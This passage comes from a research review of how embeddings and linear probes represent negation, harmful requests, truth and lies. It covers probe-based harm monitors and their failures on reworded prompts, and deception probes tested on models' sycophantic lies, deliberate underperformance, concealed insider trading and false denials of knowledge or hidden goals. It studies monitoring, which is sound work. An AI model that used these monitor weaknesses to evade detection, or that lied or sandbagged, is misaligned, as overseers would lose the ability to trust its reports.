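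*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same encoder on more varied sentences. GPT-3.5 wrote four kinds of negation and two kinds of hedge, such as "probably", for each of 31,000 sentences. Training pushed the negations away from the original sentence and pulled the hedged versions towards it. Before training, "Global warming is real" had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with a sentence saying there is no doubt that it is real. After training, the first had fallen to 0.39 and the second had risen to 0.85.

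Truong and colleagues also tested search with pairs of queries that differ in negation, each with its own correct document. An encoder succeeds only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. MPNet succeeded 8% of the time before training and 41% afterwards, but its average score on ordinary search tasks fell from 43 to 36. Llama 3, a much larger language model that received the query and both documents in one prompt, succeeded 74% of the time without extra training. When mistaking a statement for its negation would do harm, it therefore seems better to have a model compare the two texts directly than to rely on the distance between their embeddings.

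Training that treats hedged wording as a match may not suit every use. Pulling "I will probably go" towards "I will go" is reasonable if the alternative is "I will not go". But weakened obligations were among the changes that Frias's deployed check handled worst, and such training could make that problem worse.

### A test large enough to compare encoders

There is good evidence that encoders differ in how well distance follows meaning. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 encoders by making small changes to the meaning of English texts and checking whether each encoder placed a translation of the original closer to the original than to the altered version. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. On one set of 558 negations, the encoders' average accuracy across about 200 languages ranged from 0.72 to 0.95. Size does not explain the differences. LaBSE, a fairly small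 encoder trained to find translations, averaged 0.88 across all the tests, while an encoder with at least roughly ten times as many parameters averaged 0.80.

Negation was the easiest change overall. Antonyms, more general words ("bird" for "penguin") and swapped roles, such as who hired whom, were harder. But Mohr and colleagues found that negation was harder than antonyms for MPNet, which had an AUROC of 0.470 for negation and 0.894 for antonyms before any further training. The two tests use different tasks, so neither result establishes a general rule.

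Longer texts were also harder. In one collection, accuracy was about 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, even though only one sentence in each paragraph had changed. An example in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) shows how little a negation can affect cosine similarity in a long text. Negating a 44-word sentence about grants gave a cosine of 0.98 with the original, while changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave 0.96.

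Michail and colleagues did not test meaning against wording, though, because a translation usually shares few words with either English version. Their averages also include many languages that the encoders barely saw in training, so some of the spread reflects how well the encoders handle those languages.

Settling how much encoders differ would require Frias's design at a much larger scale. If the true AUROC is 0.8, ten independent pairs of each kind give a margin of error of about ±0.20, which would hide most of the differences between encoders. With 500 pairs of each kind, it would be about ±0.03. Researchers could collect 500 instructions from medicine, law, software and other fields, and have several separate teams write the four variants of each. The reversals should include negations, antonyms, weakened obligations and changed quantities, and several people should label every pair.

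For each encoder, the researchers would compare reversals with paraphrases at matched word overlap to measure how well distance tracks the decision when wording is equally similar. They would also compare high-overlap reversals with low-overlap restatements to see which pairs are closer in ordinary text. Finally, they could train a probe on one team's texts to tell instructions to act from instructions to refrain, and test it on the other teams' texts. If the probe succeeds where distance fails, the encoder represents the distinction, but other differences affect distance more. If both fail, the distinction is probably absent, or at least not available along a single direction.

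## Is harmfulness represented apart from its usual wording?

Harmful requests tend to share vocabulary and phrasing as well as harmful aims, so a probe can separate them from harmless requests by their wording alone. Some researchers have found that probes for harmful requests fail badly on new data, while others have found a single direction that works on almost every dataset they tried.

### Probes that followed the sentence pattern

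In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful prompts in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using the last token's vector at the last layer. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually over 95% accurate on the same kind of data. So wording was enough to solve the task, although this doesn't prove that the probes relied on it.

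The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of harmful prompts with something harmless, keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the rewrites so that they no longer followed the original sentence pattern, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The content was harmless both times, so the form of the sentence must have accounted for most of the difference in accuracy.

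This is good evidence about the probes but weaker evidence about the models. In the probes' training data, the sentence pattern and the harm always occurred together, so nothing in training favoured one over the other. The rewrites were also odd, because GPT-4o was told to use harmless words that looked or sounded like the originals. Many rewrites must therefore have been closer to the harmful training prompts than to any harmless ones.

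Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models were right at least 96% of the time. They concluded that the models understand harmfulness but that probes fail to use this understanding. However, they asked only about the original prompts, not the rewrites, and a word counter can also classify the originals well.

Harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites fell in the same cluster when plotted along the two directions in which the representations varied most. Similarly, reversed instructions usually lie close to the originals. But such a plot would not show a harm direction that accounts for little of the variation.

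### A direction that carried over to new prompts

Llorente-Saguer looked for such a direction in 12 small models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The training data were 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 100 ordinary ones from Alpaca, without the final punctuation that would have revealed which ones were harmful. The test data included harmful prompts from two other collections and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program).

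The mean AUROC was 0.982. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, the direction detected 79.7% of harmful ones. A plain difference of means had nearly the same AUROC, 0.975, but detected only 70.6%. Even the better result could be hard to use, because if 100 of 100,000 requests were harmful, a monitor with these rates would detect about 80 of them and raise 999 false alarms.

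Four of the 12 models were versions with their refusal mechanism removed. Their AUROCs were within 0.003 of those for the corresponding models that could still refuse, so the direction does not just track whether a model is about to refuse.

In the same experiments, distance revealed little about harm. Llorente-Saguer measured the angle between each prompt's vector and the average harmless vector, a form of cosine distance that needs no harmful examples. Its AUROC averaged about 0.61 and stayed below 0.78 in every model. Projecting the prompts onto the main axis of variation among harmless ones gave a somewhat higher average, 0.665. At a 1% false-alarm rate, both methods caught under 5% of harmful prompts in every model. Both AUROC averages are somewhat inflated because the analysis reversed any score below 0.5.

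The harm direction is at an average angle of about 82° to that main axis, so only about 2% of its squared length lies along the axis. This explains why the main axis is a poor detector of harm. The harm direction could still overlap with the second or third largest axis of variation, so the angle doesn't show that harm takes up little of the space.

Llorente-Saguer tested whether other directions carried the same information by removing the difference of means from the representations and training a new direction on what was left. With vectors that held the largest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens, the AUROC fell to an average of 0.598 in the four instruction-tuned models, so most of what this method could detect lay along one direction. With last-token vectors, the new direction still reached 0.780.

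The directions from these two kinds of vector are about 73° apart and seem to carry largely separate information. Removing the last-token direction from the largest-value vectors changed their AUROC by no more than 0.02.

### Why the results differ

The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues repeated one of their tests at the first, middle and last layers of three models, and the probes detected only 23% to 46% of AdvBench's harmful prompts across these layers and models.

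Part of the explanation may be that the two studies report different measures. Suppose a probe's threshold is 5, and in a new collection the harmful prompts score 3 and 4 and the harmless ones 1 and 2. The probe misses every harmful prompt, so its accuracy on them is 0%, but it ranks them all above the harmless ones, so its AUROC is 1. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in another collection, OR-Bench, although the probes still ranked OR-Bench's prompts better than chance.

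But a misplaced threshold can't explain all the failures that Wang and colleagues found. On new collections of harmful prompts, their probes' accuracy ranged from 0% to 43%. They also tested the probes on Dolly, a new collection of harmless prompts. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful prompts than of Dolly's harmless ones, so at its threshold it did worse than flagging prompts at random.

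The training collections are a more likely cause. The worst results came from probes trained to distinguish Alpaca's instructions from the harmful collection ForbiddenQuestions. A probe could do this well by separating instructions from questions, but it would then classify AdvBench's harmful instructions as harmless. Llorente-Saguer used instructions for both groups, so probes could not rely on that difference.

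The choice of harmless test prompts also matters. Llorente-Saguer did not compare the direction with a classifier that uses only the prompt text. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) did, using a very similar method in five larger models. A text-only classifier could separate XSTest's harmless prompts from AdvBench's harmful ones almost perfectly, so this pairing is an easier test than XSTest's alarming words suggest.

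XSTest is much harder when researchers use the harmful prompts written to go with it, such as "How can I kill a person?" for the question about the Python process. Tsatsos did this with four models, always testing on types of prompt that the probe had not seen in training. The probes from XSTest were then tried on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts also sound harmful. The table gives AUROC for all three comparisons, the first of them from Schwarz:

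| Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Internal representations | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | XSTest | 0.996–0.999 | 0.976–0.987 |
| XSTest | XSTest | 0.878–0.931 | 0.728 |
| OR-Bench | OR-Bench | 0.669–0.840 | 0.640 |

The middle row is fairly good evidence that the representations contain information about harm that word and character counts miss. On OR-Bench, the advantage ranged from 0.03 in one model to 0.20 in another. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they were partly responding to how harmful a prompt sounds.

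### Harm, or a plan to refuse?

The choice of token can change what a harm score measures. A chat system adds a few formatting tokens between the user's request and the model's reply. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that harmfulness can be read at the last token of the request, and the decision to refuse at the last formatting token. They built a monitor, Latent Guard, that compares a request with the average harmful and harmless vectors, μ₁ and μ₀:

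score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₀)]

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this score and many others on 15 models. To separate harm from refusal, they used prompts on which two models disagreed, with one refusing and the other answering. They calculated how well each model's score predicted its own refusals on these prompts:

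Π = AUROC(A) + AUROC(B) − 1

If both scores depend only on the request, they rank the prompts in the same order. B refused exactly the prompts that A answered, so in that case a score that predicts A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.6 predicts B's with an AUROC of 0.4, and Π is 0. If each model's score reflects its own decision and both AUROCs are 0.7, Π is 0.4.

For Latent Guard, Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. One harmless prompt asked for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. A Llama model answered it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the end of the request, apparently because of the alarming word. A Gemma model refused it, and Latent Guard flagged it only just before the reply. A high score just before the reply may therefore mean the model is about to refuse, whether or not the request is harmful.

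The end of the request is the better place to look for a representation of harm itself. There, Mishra and colleagues tested several methods on requests whose wording pointed to the wrong answer, giving each method the same 2,000 training examples per class. Latent Guard, which uses distances, had a median AUROC of 0.65, lower than a classifier based on word counts (0.75), one based on sentence embeddings (0.79) and a linear probe on the model's representations (0.81).

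Sentence embeddings capture some meaning as well as wording, so the small gap between them and the probe does not mean that the probe detects only surface wording. When the researchers set the threshold using harmless requests with alarming words, the probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the models' own refusals did with the same number of false alarms, while the best embedding classifier caught only 3 points more. But at that threshold, the probe also flagged 59% of another group of unusually worded harmless requests, so it had not learned a general distinction between harmful and harmless.

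### Posts about self-harm

Harm is a broad category, and a narrower one such as self-harm might have a clearer direction. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained probes on representations of social media posts from four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The AUROC of each model's best probe evidently depended more on the collection of posts than on the model, ranging from 0.70 to 0.82 on one collection and from 0.92 to 0.97 on the other.

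The errors on the harder collection suggest that the probes relied on vocabulary. The probes mostly missed posts that described self-harm figuratively or mentioned news, legal matters or pop culture. The false alarms were mostly mental health advocacy, posts with content warnings, and descriptions of someone else's crisis, which use similar words without expressing the writer's own distress. There was no text-only comparison, so it is unclear how much the probes detected beyond the wording.

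The researchers also measured how far apart the two groups were along the difference of means. They used Cohen's d, which is the gap between the groups' averages in units of the spread within them. On the harder collection, Gemma had the best probe, with an AUROC of 0.82, but the smallest gap, with d = 0.71. If the scores are normally distributed, d corresponds to

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. For Gemma this comes to about 0.69, well below what the probe achieved. For the smaller Llama model, d was 1.26, which corresponds to 0.81, the same as its probe. Gemma's information about self-harm therefore seems to be spread over several directions that the probe can combine, and the difference of means misses much of it.

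The direction also changed from layer to layer. Directions from neighbouring layers had average cosine similarities of 0.76 to 0.92, but between the first and last thirds of the network the average was 0.14 to 0.38. A monitor that uses a direction from an early layer would probably work poorly on a late layer.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Schwarz's test comes closest so far to being decisive. It uses 450 pairs of requests. Each pair has a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic, phrased similarly. For example, one might ask for help spreading a malicious program and the other for help analysing it after an attack. Language models wrote the candidates, and Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand.

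The directions came from AdvBench and Alpaca, as in Llorente-Saguer's study. On the main set of 70 pairs, their AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.70 and 0.86. Text-only classifiers with the same training fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, close to chance. So the directions carried some information about harm beyond topic and wording, but much less than the original scores suggested.

The harmful request still scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. The AUROC can be much lower than this if the topic also affects the score. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 3 and 2 in a pair about medicine, and 7 and 6 in a pair about malware. Both pairs are in the right order, but the harmless malware request scores higher than the harmful medical one, so no single threshold separates harmful from harmless requests, and the AUROC is 0.75.

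Thresholds set to catch about 95% of AdvBench's harmful prompts caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The same thresholds flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so testing on XSTest alone would have made the monitor seem safe to use.

Better training data helped a great deal. In three of the models, Schwarz computed a new direction from a separate collection of about 3,000 requests in 43 categories, using a difference of means corrected for the spread within groups. This direction reached an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 on the 70 pairs and put every pair in the right order, without training on any of them. The representations therefore contained the distinction, but the direction from AdvBench and Alpaca had captured it poorly.

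It is still unclear whether this distinction goes beyond wording. Probes trained on some of the pairs and tested on others reached 0.98 or more, but a classifier trained the same way on word counts reached 0.955. Adding the model's representations to a text-only classifier did not improve its performance. The pairs shared topics and sentence frames, but the words describing the requested actions evidently still indicated which requests were harmful.

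### A stricter matched-pair test

To settle the question, researchers would need pairs of requests on which a text-only classifier stays at chance even after training on similar pairs. They could swap the roles while keeping nearly the same words. The harmless version might be, "My brother is taking our grandmother's savings and I want to stop him. What can I do?" and the harmful one, "I am taking our grandmother's savings and my brother wants to stop me. What can I do?" In other pairs, the writer would protect the grandmother in both versions, or "stop me" would appear in the harmless request, so that no word or phrase would consistently indicate harm.

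The training and test pairs should cover different topics. *CG-Probes* (2026), a study of patients' queries, pairs queries within a topic and keeps each topic entirely in training, validation or testing. As in the proposed test of encoders, about 500 pairs would be enough, a different team should write the test pairs, and several people should label each request, since they may disagree about borderline harm.

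The researchers would then train a probe on the model's activations at the end of each request and compare it with two classifiers, one based on word counts and one on sentence embeddings. If the probe ranked harmful requests well above harmless ones on new topics while the word-count classifier stayed at chance, the model would represent harmfulness apart from its usual wording. If the embedding classifier did as well as the probe, general sentence meaning would be enough to make the distinction, and it would not be specific to the model's own processing.

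If the probe failed too, the researchers should ask the model directly which requests are harmful. A model that answered correctly could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but it might do so only when asked, or store the distinction in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The same material could be used to test distance by adding a paraphrase of each harmful request that shares few of its words. A filter based on closeness to known harmful requests would work only if each harmful request were closer to its paraphrase than to its harmless partner. Most models would probably fail this test, given how embeddings represent reversed instructions, even if a probe could distinguish the harmful request from the harmless one.

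## Is there one direction for truth and honesty, or many?

The honesty of an answer depends on what the speaker believes, while a request is harmful or harmless regardless of what the model believes. A tour guide who sincerely gives the wrong date for a castle says something false without lying. If the guide believes that wrong date but gives visitors a different one to mislead them, the guide is lying, even if the different date happens to be right.

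*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as an assertion that the model believes to be false. It takes the model's belief to be whatever the model consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie. Most collections of true and false statements can't separate truth from honesty, because the model's beliefs about them are correct and nothing pressures it to lie. A probe that does well on such a collection could be tracking what is true, what the model believes, or some feature of the wording.

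### What negation does to a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that truth directions found in one set of statements often also separated true from false statements in others. Levinstein and Herrmann found that some earlier truth probes failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. Researchers have since debated how general these directions are.

A baseline that uses only wording helps to show which of Marks and Tegmark's transfers are impressive. Garg trained classifiers on the words and short letter sequences in each statement. On most collections, wording predicted truth little better than chance, but on two collections of number comparisons it reached accuracies of 0.97 and 0.99. A probe's success within those two collections is therefore little evidence of a truth direction. Transfers between collections are a better test. The table compares accuracy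 from wording alone with the accuracy that Marks and Tegmark published for two Llama-2 models, where guessing would give 0.50:

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
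| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two transfers clearly go beyond wording, but the last two mostly fail. A sentence that starts with a big number is usually true if it continues "is larger than" and usually false if it continues "is smaller than". The wording classifier therefore gets every test sentence wrong, and the smaller model's probe does almost as badly. In both successful transfers, the training data included a relation and its opposite, so this kind of shortcut wouldn't work.

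The answer also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same form from layer 4 onwards. But on negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means they ranked false sentences above true ones almost every time. Probes from the middle layers handled both forms well.

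A formula that Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 accounts for the reversal. It describes a statement's representation as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose relation to truth flips when the statement contains a "not". For the city sentences, τp is +1 whenever the city really is in the country named, whether the sentence affirms or denies it. So t_P may reflect little more than that "Paris" and "France" belong together.

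Suppose t_G and t_P are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 2. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences will point roughly along t_G + t_P. Leaving out μ, it scores a true affirmative sentence 1 + 4 = 5, a true negated sentence 1 − 4 = −3, and a false negated sentence +3, so it reliably misclassifies negated sentences. If the lengths are equal, it scores all negated sentences 0 and can't separate true from false. If t_G is longer, it classifies them correctly. Training on both forms solves the problem at any layer where t_G exists, because the t_P terms cancel in the difference between the true and false averages.

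Poulis and colleagues found that the balance shifted from t_P to t_G in later layers. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers t_G dominated.

A direction estimated this way can be quite robust. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one to Qwen3-32B and reused it unchanged in 15 models, where it separated new true and false statements with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00. But at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, the median detection rate was only 50%.

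*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer toy model to give one possible reason why a model that only predicts text would develop a truth direction. In the toy model's training data, true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false. If a text has already placed Paris in Italy, its next claim is probably false too, so keeping track of truth helps the model predict what comes next.

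Truth directions also seem limited to fairly simple statements. Poulis and colleagues tried sentences that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on a two-city version, which a model can solve without really counting, had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version, while a probe trained on five cities reached 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two. Putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement also changed the directions. Probes trained without the question became unreliable at some layers, but probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to facts.

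### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that the choice between one truth direction and many is a false one. They think that a model has some directions that work for every kind of truth, some that work for several kinds, and some that work for only one. To test this, they collected true and false statements of five kinds:

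| Kind of truth | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

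They also built two collections of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked a model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a message from a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a particular answer. An answer counted as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the user's. In the honest cases, the user preferred the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement. Such lies were fairly rare, at 8.5% for Llama-3.3-70B, the main model in the study.

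In the other collection, the prompt instructed the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The researchers labelled true statements as lies because the user would expect false ones. It is reasonable to reject that labelling, since by Al Zami and colleagues' definition, a true statement that the model believes is not a lie, whatever the user expects. The collection is more useful for testing whether a probe detects literal truth or compliance with the user's request.

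Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new items from its own collection. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the others. For instance, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. These probes also worked on most of the older honesty tests, in which models conceal insider trading, deliberately do badly on an evaluation, or lie while playing a role. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on the collection with reversed expectations.

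The two failures mean different things. With reversed expectations, a probe that followed literal truth perfectly would score 0, because the labels are reversed, and one that followed the user's expectations would score 1. A score near 0.5 fits neither, so the instruction to pretend must change the representations in a way that ordinary truth probes can't handle. Probes trained on the reversed collection and tested on ordinary truths scored about 0.28, as we would expect if they had partly learned literal truth with the sign flipped.

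The failure on sycophantic lies is more worrying for anyone who wants to monitor a model, because models tell such lies without being told to deceive. A probe trained on sycophantic lies detects them well, so the information is present, but not along the direction that a probe for facts uses.

Part of this separation may come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in Llama-70B and Llama-8B before post-training, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether it causes the behaviour. In two Qwen models, the shift appeared only when they penalised large probe weights more heavily, so it depends partly on the probe's training.

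### A cosine that counts only what varies

The plain cosine between truth directions from different tasks is a misleading measure of whether models have separate notions of truth, because plain cosines can be arbitrary. These cosines are often close to 0, and some researchers have concluded from this that the notions are separate. However, Ying and colleagues found cosines near 0 for most pairs of collections, including pairs between which probes transferred almost perfectly.

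Their alternative, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, weights the comparison by how much the test data vary. For probes with weights w_A and w_B,

weighted cosine = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √( (w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) )

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. Take the probes (1,1) and (1,−1), and suppose that the first coordinate of the data has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The plain cosine is 1 − 1 = 0 before we even divide by the lengths. In the weighted version, the top of the fraction is 100 − 1 = 99 and the bottom is 100 + 1 = 101, so the result is 0.98.

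The probes differ only in their weight on the second coordinate, which barely changes from one item to the next. An item at (10,1) scores 11 on one probe and 9 on the other, and an item at (−10,1) scores −9 and −11, so the two probes rank the items in the same order. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same data. Stretching an axis doesn't change it, because the probes' weights shrink as the data's variance grows.

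Ying and colleagues' data had thousands of coordinates but varied substantially along fewer than 200 directions, so most of the directions that count toward a plain cosine are irrelevant. They compared each probe with one trained on the test collection. The weighted cosine between the two predicted the first probe's AUROC on that collection with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine.

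A follow-up, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explains why the fit is so close. As with the self-harm posts, if the scores are normally distributed, a probe's AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where s is Cohen's d, the gap between the groups relative to the spread within them. If the groups are also equal in size and the reference probe is nearly perfect, then

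weighted cosine ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

When s is 0, the AUROC is 0.50 and the weighted cosine is 0. They rise to 0.76 and 0.45 when s is 1, and to 0.92 and 0.71 when s is 2. Both curves flatten similarly as s grows, so AUROC is nearly linear in the weighted cosine. In three models and 24 collections, some of them unrelated to truth, R² stayed above 0.93, while for the plain cosine it fell as low as 0.06. R² was lower, at 0.79, when the probes were differences of means.

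The 0.98 is less remarkable than it sounds because, by the same formulas, a probe whose scores correlate with those of a nearly perfect probe must itself be good. Calculating the weighted cosine also requires labelled examples from the test collection, and anyone who has those can measure the AUROC directly. Al Zami and colleagues make a similar point, and in their own data the advantage was smaller, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. The weighted cosine is less useful as a forecasting tool than as a way to show that perpendicular truth directions are not evidence of separate notions of truth.

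### One direction, or a sum of several?

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their collections together, it did well on each one, including both kinds of lie. They infer that general truth directions exist even though probes trained on a single collection don't find them.

In a sense that is right, but the result doesn't show that the model itself has anything general. Suppose that true and false facts differ by (2,0), and that honest and sycophantic answers differ by (0,2). These differences are perpendicular, so a probe for facts, (1,0), is useless for sycophancy. But the probe (1,1) finds a gap of 2 in both cases, and it will detect both if the other variation is small. Training on both collections would find this probe, while a probe trained on only one would fail on the other, which is the pattern Ying and colleagues saw. A space with thousands of coordinates has room for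 many such sums. Ying and colleagues raise the same possibility when they discuss steering.

Their other experiments give some evidence that the kinds of truth overlap. They used a method called LEACE to remove the information that linear probes use to detect one kind of truth, then trained new probes on the remaining kinds. The new probes still worked on their own kind and scored at chance on the removed kind. On the others, they transferred well or failed depending on which kind had been removed. If all kinds shared a single direction, removing it would have made the probes fail on every kind, and if the directions were fully separate, the probes would not have transferred at all. When they fitted a model of shared and separate directions to these results, it relied mostly on directions shared by three to six of the collections.

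They also removed the general directions and searched each collection for remaining directions that separated true statements from false ones. They found some that worked in one collection but were close to chance in the others. These could be narrow truth directions, but a quirk of one collection would produce the same pattern. A language model wrote the statements in four of the five collections, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have introduced such quirks.

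A better test of generality is to train a probe on several kinds of lie and test it on a kind left out of training. Al Zami and colleagues did this for Llama-3.3-70B with six collections. Probes trained on one collection had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the others. Probes trained on five collections averaged 0.850 on the sixth. This suggests that the kinds of lie have something in common, although one of the five may simply resemble the sixth.

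Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found signs of common structure even when they trained a probe only on lies told during role-play in Llama-8B. The probe's AUROC was 0.71 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.61 on deliberate underperformance. They then broke the role-play data into its 100 main directions of variation and searched for small sets of these that helped on each new task. With about 15 directions, probes trained only on role-play reached 0.93 and 0.83. The directions that transferred were not the ones the original probe had weighted most heavily. But the search used labelled examples from the new tasks, so it may have partly assembled a detector for each task. When a language model instead chose directions from their descriptions, without seeing the new tasks, the probes reached 0.88 on insider trading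 but only 0.66 on underperformance.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue for many directions in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained each probe on the same factual statements under an honest and a dishonest instruction, and cut off the end of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether it was true. The choice of instructions explained about 71% of the variation in performance. Over ten tests of deception, the best all-round probe in Gemma-2-9B had an average AUROC of 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each test from those trained with instructions aimed at specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, raised the average to 0.797.

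Part of that gain is an artefact, because the highest of many scores will beat the average even if the differences between probes are noise. But noise can't explain the largest gain. On one test of lying under pressure, the probe from a generic instruction to be deceptive scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while the probe from an instruction about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

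### Lies in the same words as honest answers

A wording baseline is as important for lies as for truth. In one part of Liars' Bench, the collection that Al Zami and colleagues used, a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question even though earlier tests showed that it does. 125 of Llama's 139 lies there are denials of knowledge, while most of the honest answers are not. Flagging every denial as a lie gives an AUROC of 0.916 without looking inside the model.

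Al Zami and colleagues had models play deceptive and honest characters, and used the difference of means as their direction. On five collections of Llama's lies, this direction had an average AUROC of 0.899, compared with 0.778 for an ordinary probe at the same layer. On the denials, though, it seemed to follow the wording. A version built only from characters who conceal or admit what they know flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials.

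They therefore looked at cases in which the model gave exactly the same reply, "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They also built a knowledge direction without using any lies that the model had told. It is the difference between questions that the model can answer and questions that nobody can, with the same denial inserted after each. To see what counts as a good score, they tried 1,000 random directions:

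| Model | Best role-play direction | Knowledge direction | Top of the range for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

(The range covers the middle 95% of the random directions. Gemma's replies shared only an opening sentence, and it had just 34 lies, too few to settle much.)

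Random directions can score above 0.7 here because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, and questions differ in many ways. The knowledge direction's result fits the idea that the model represents whether it knows the answer, but some other difference between the questions could also explain it. Outside this test the direction was unreliable, and on some of Gemma's lies it ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

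If the knowledge direction does measure knowledge, someone may be able to detect this kind of lie without a lie direction, by checking whether the model knows the answer but says it doesn't. Detecting sycophantic lies would require comparing the model's answer with the one it would have given without the user's influence.

More flexible probes can also separate lies from honest answers with the same content. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on about 153,000 varied examples. The transformer distinguished a model that falsely denied having a hidden goal from one that truthfully denied having the same goal, with an AUROC of 0.995. Because it takes input from many layers and tokens at once, this result is not evidence for a single direction.

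### Does the model use these directions?

A direction that detects truth need not affect what a model says. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-8B with 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a truth direction to the model's internal state and measured the change:

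change = Δ [ log P(correct) − log P(wrong) ]

Directions specific to one collection raised this difference by 0.05 on average, increasing the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction was slightly harmful, lowering the difference by 0.07 and those odds by about 7%.

Both effects are small and are mostly changes in the model's confidence in answers it already favoured. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the general direction, which mixes facts with sycophancy, because the questions tested factual knowledge and so suited directions from factual collections. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The experiment gave the model no reason to lie, so it doesn't show whether a general direction would make a model more honest.

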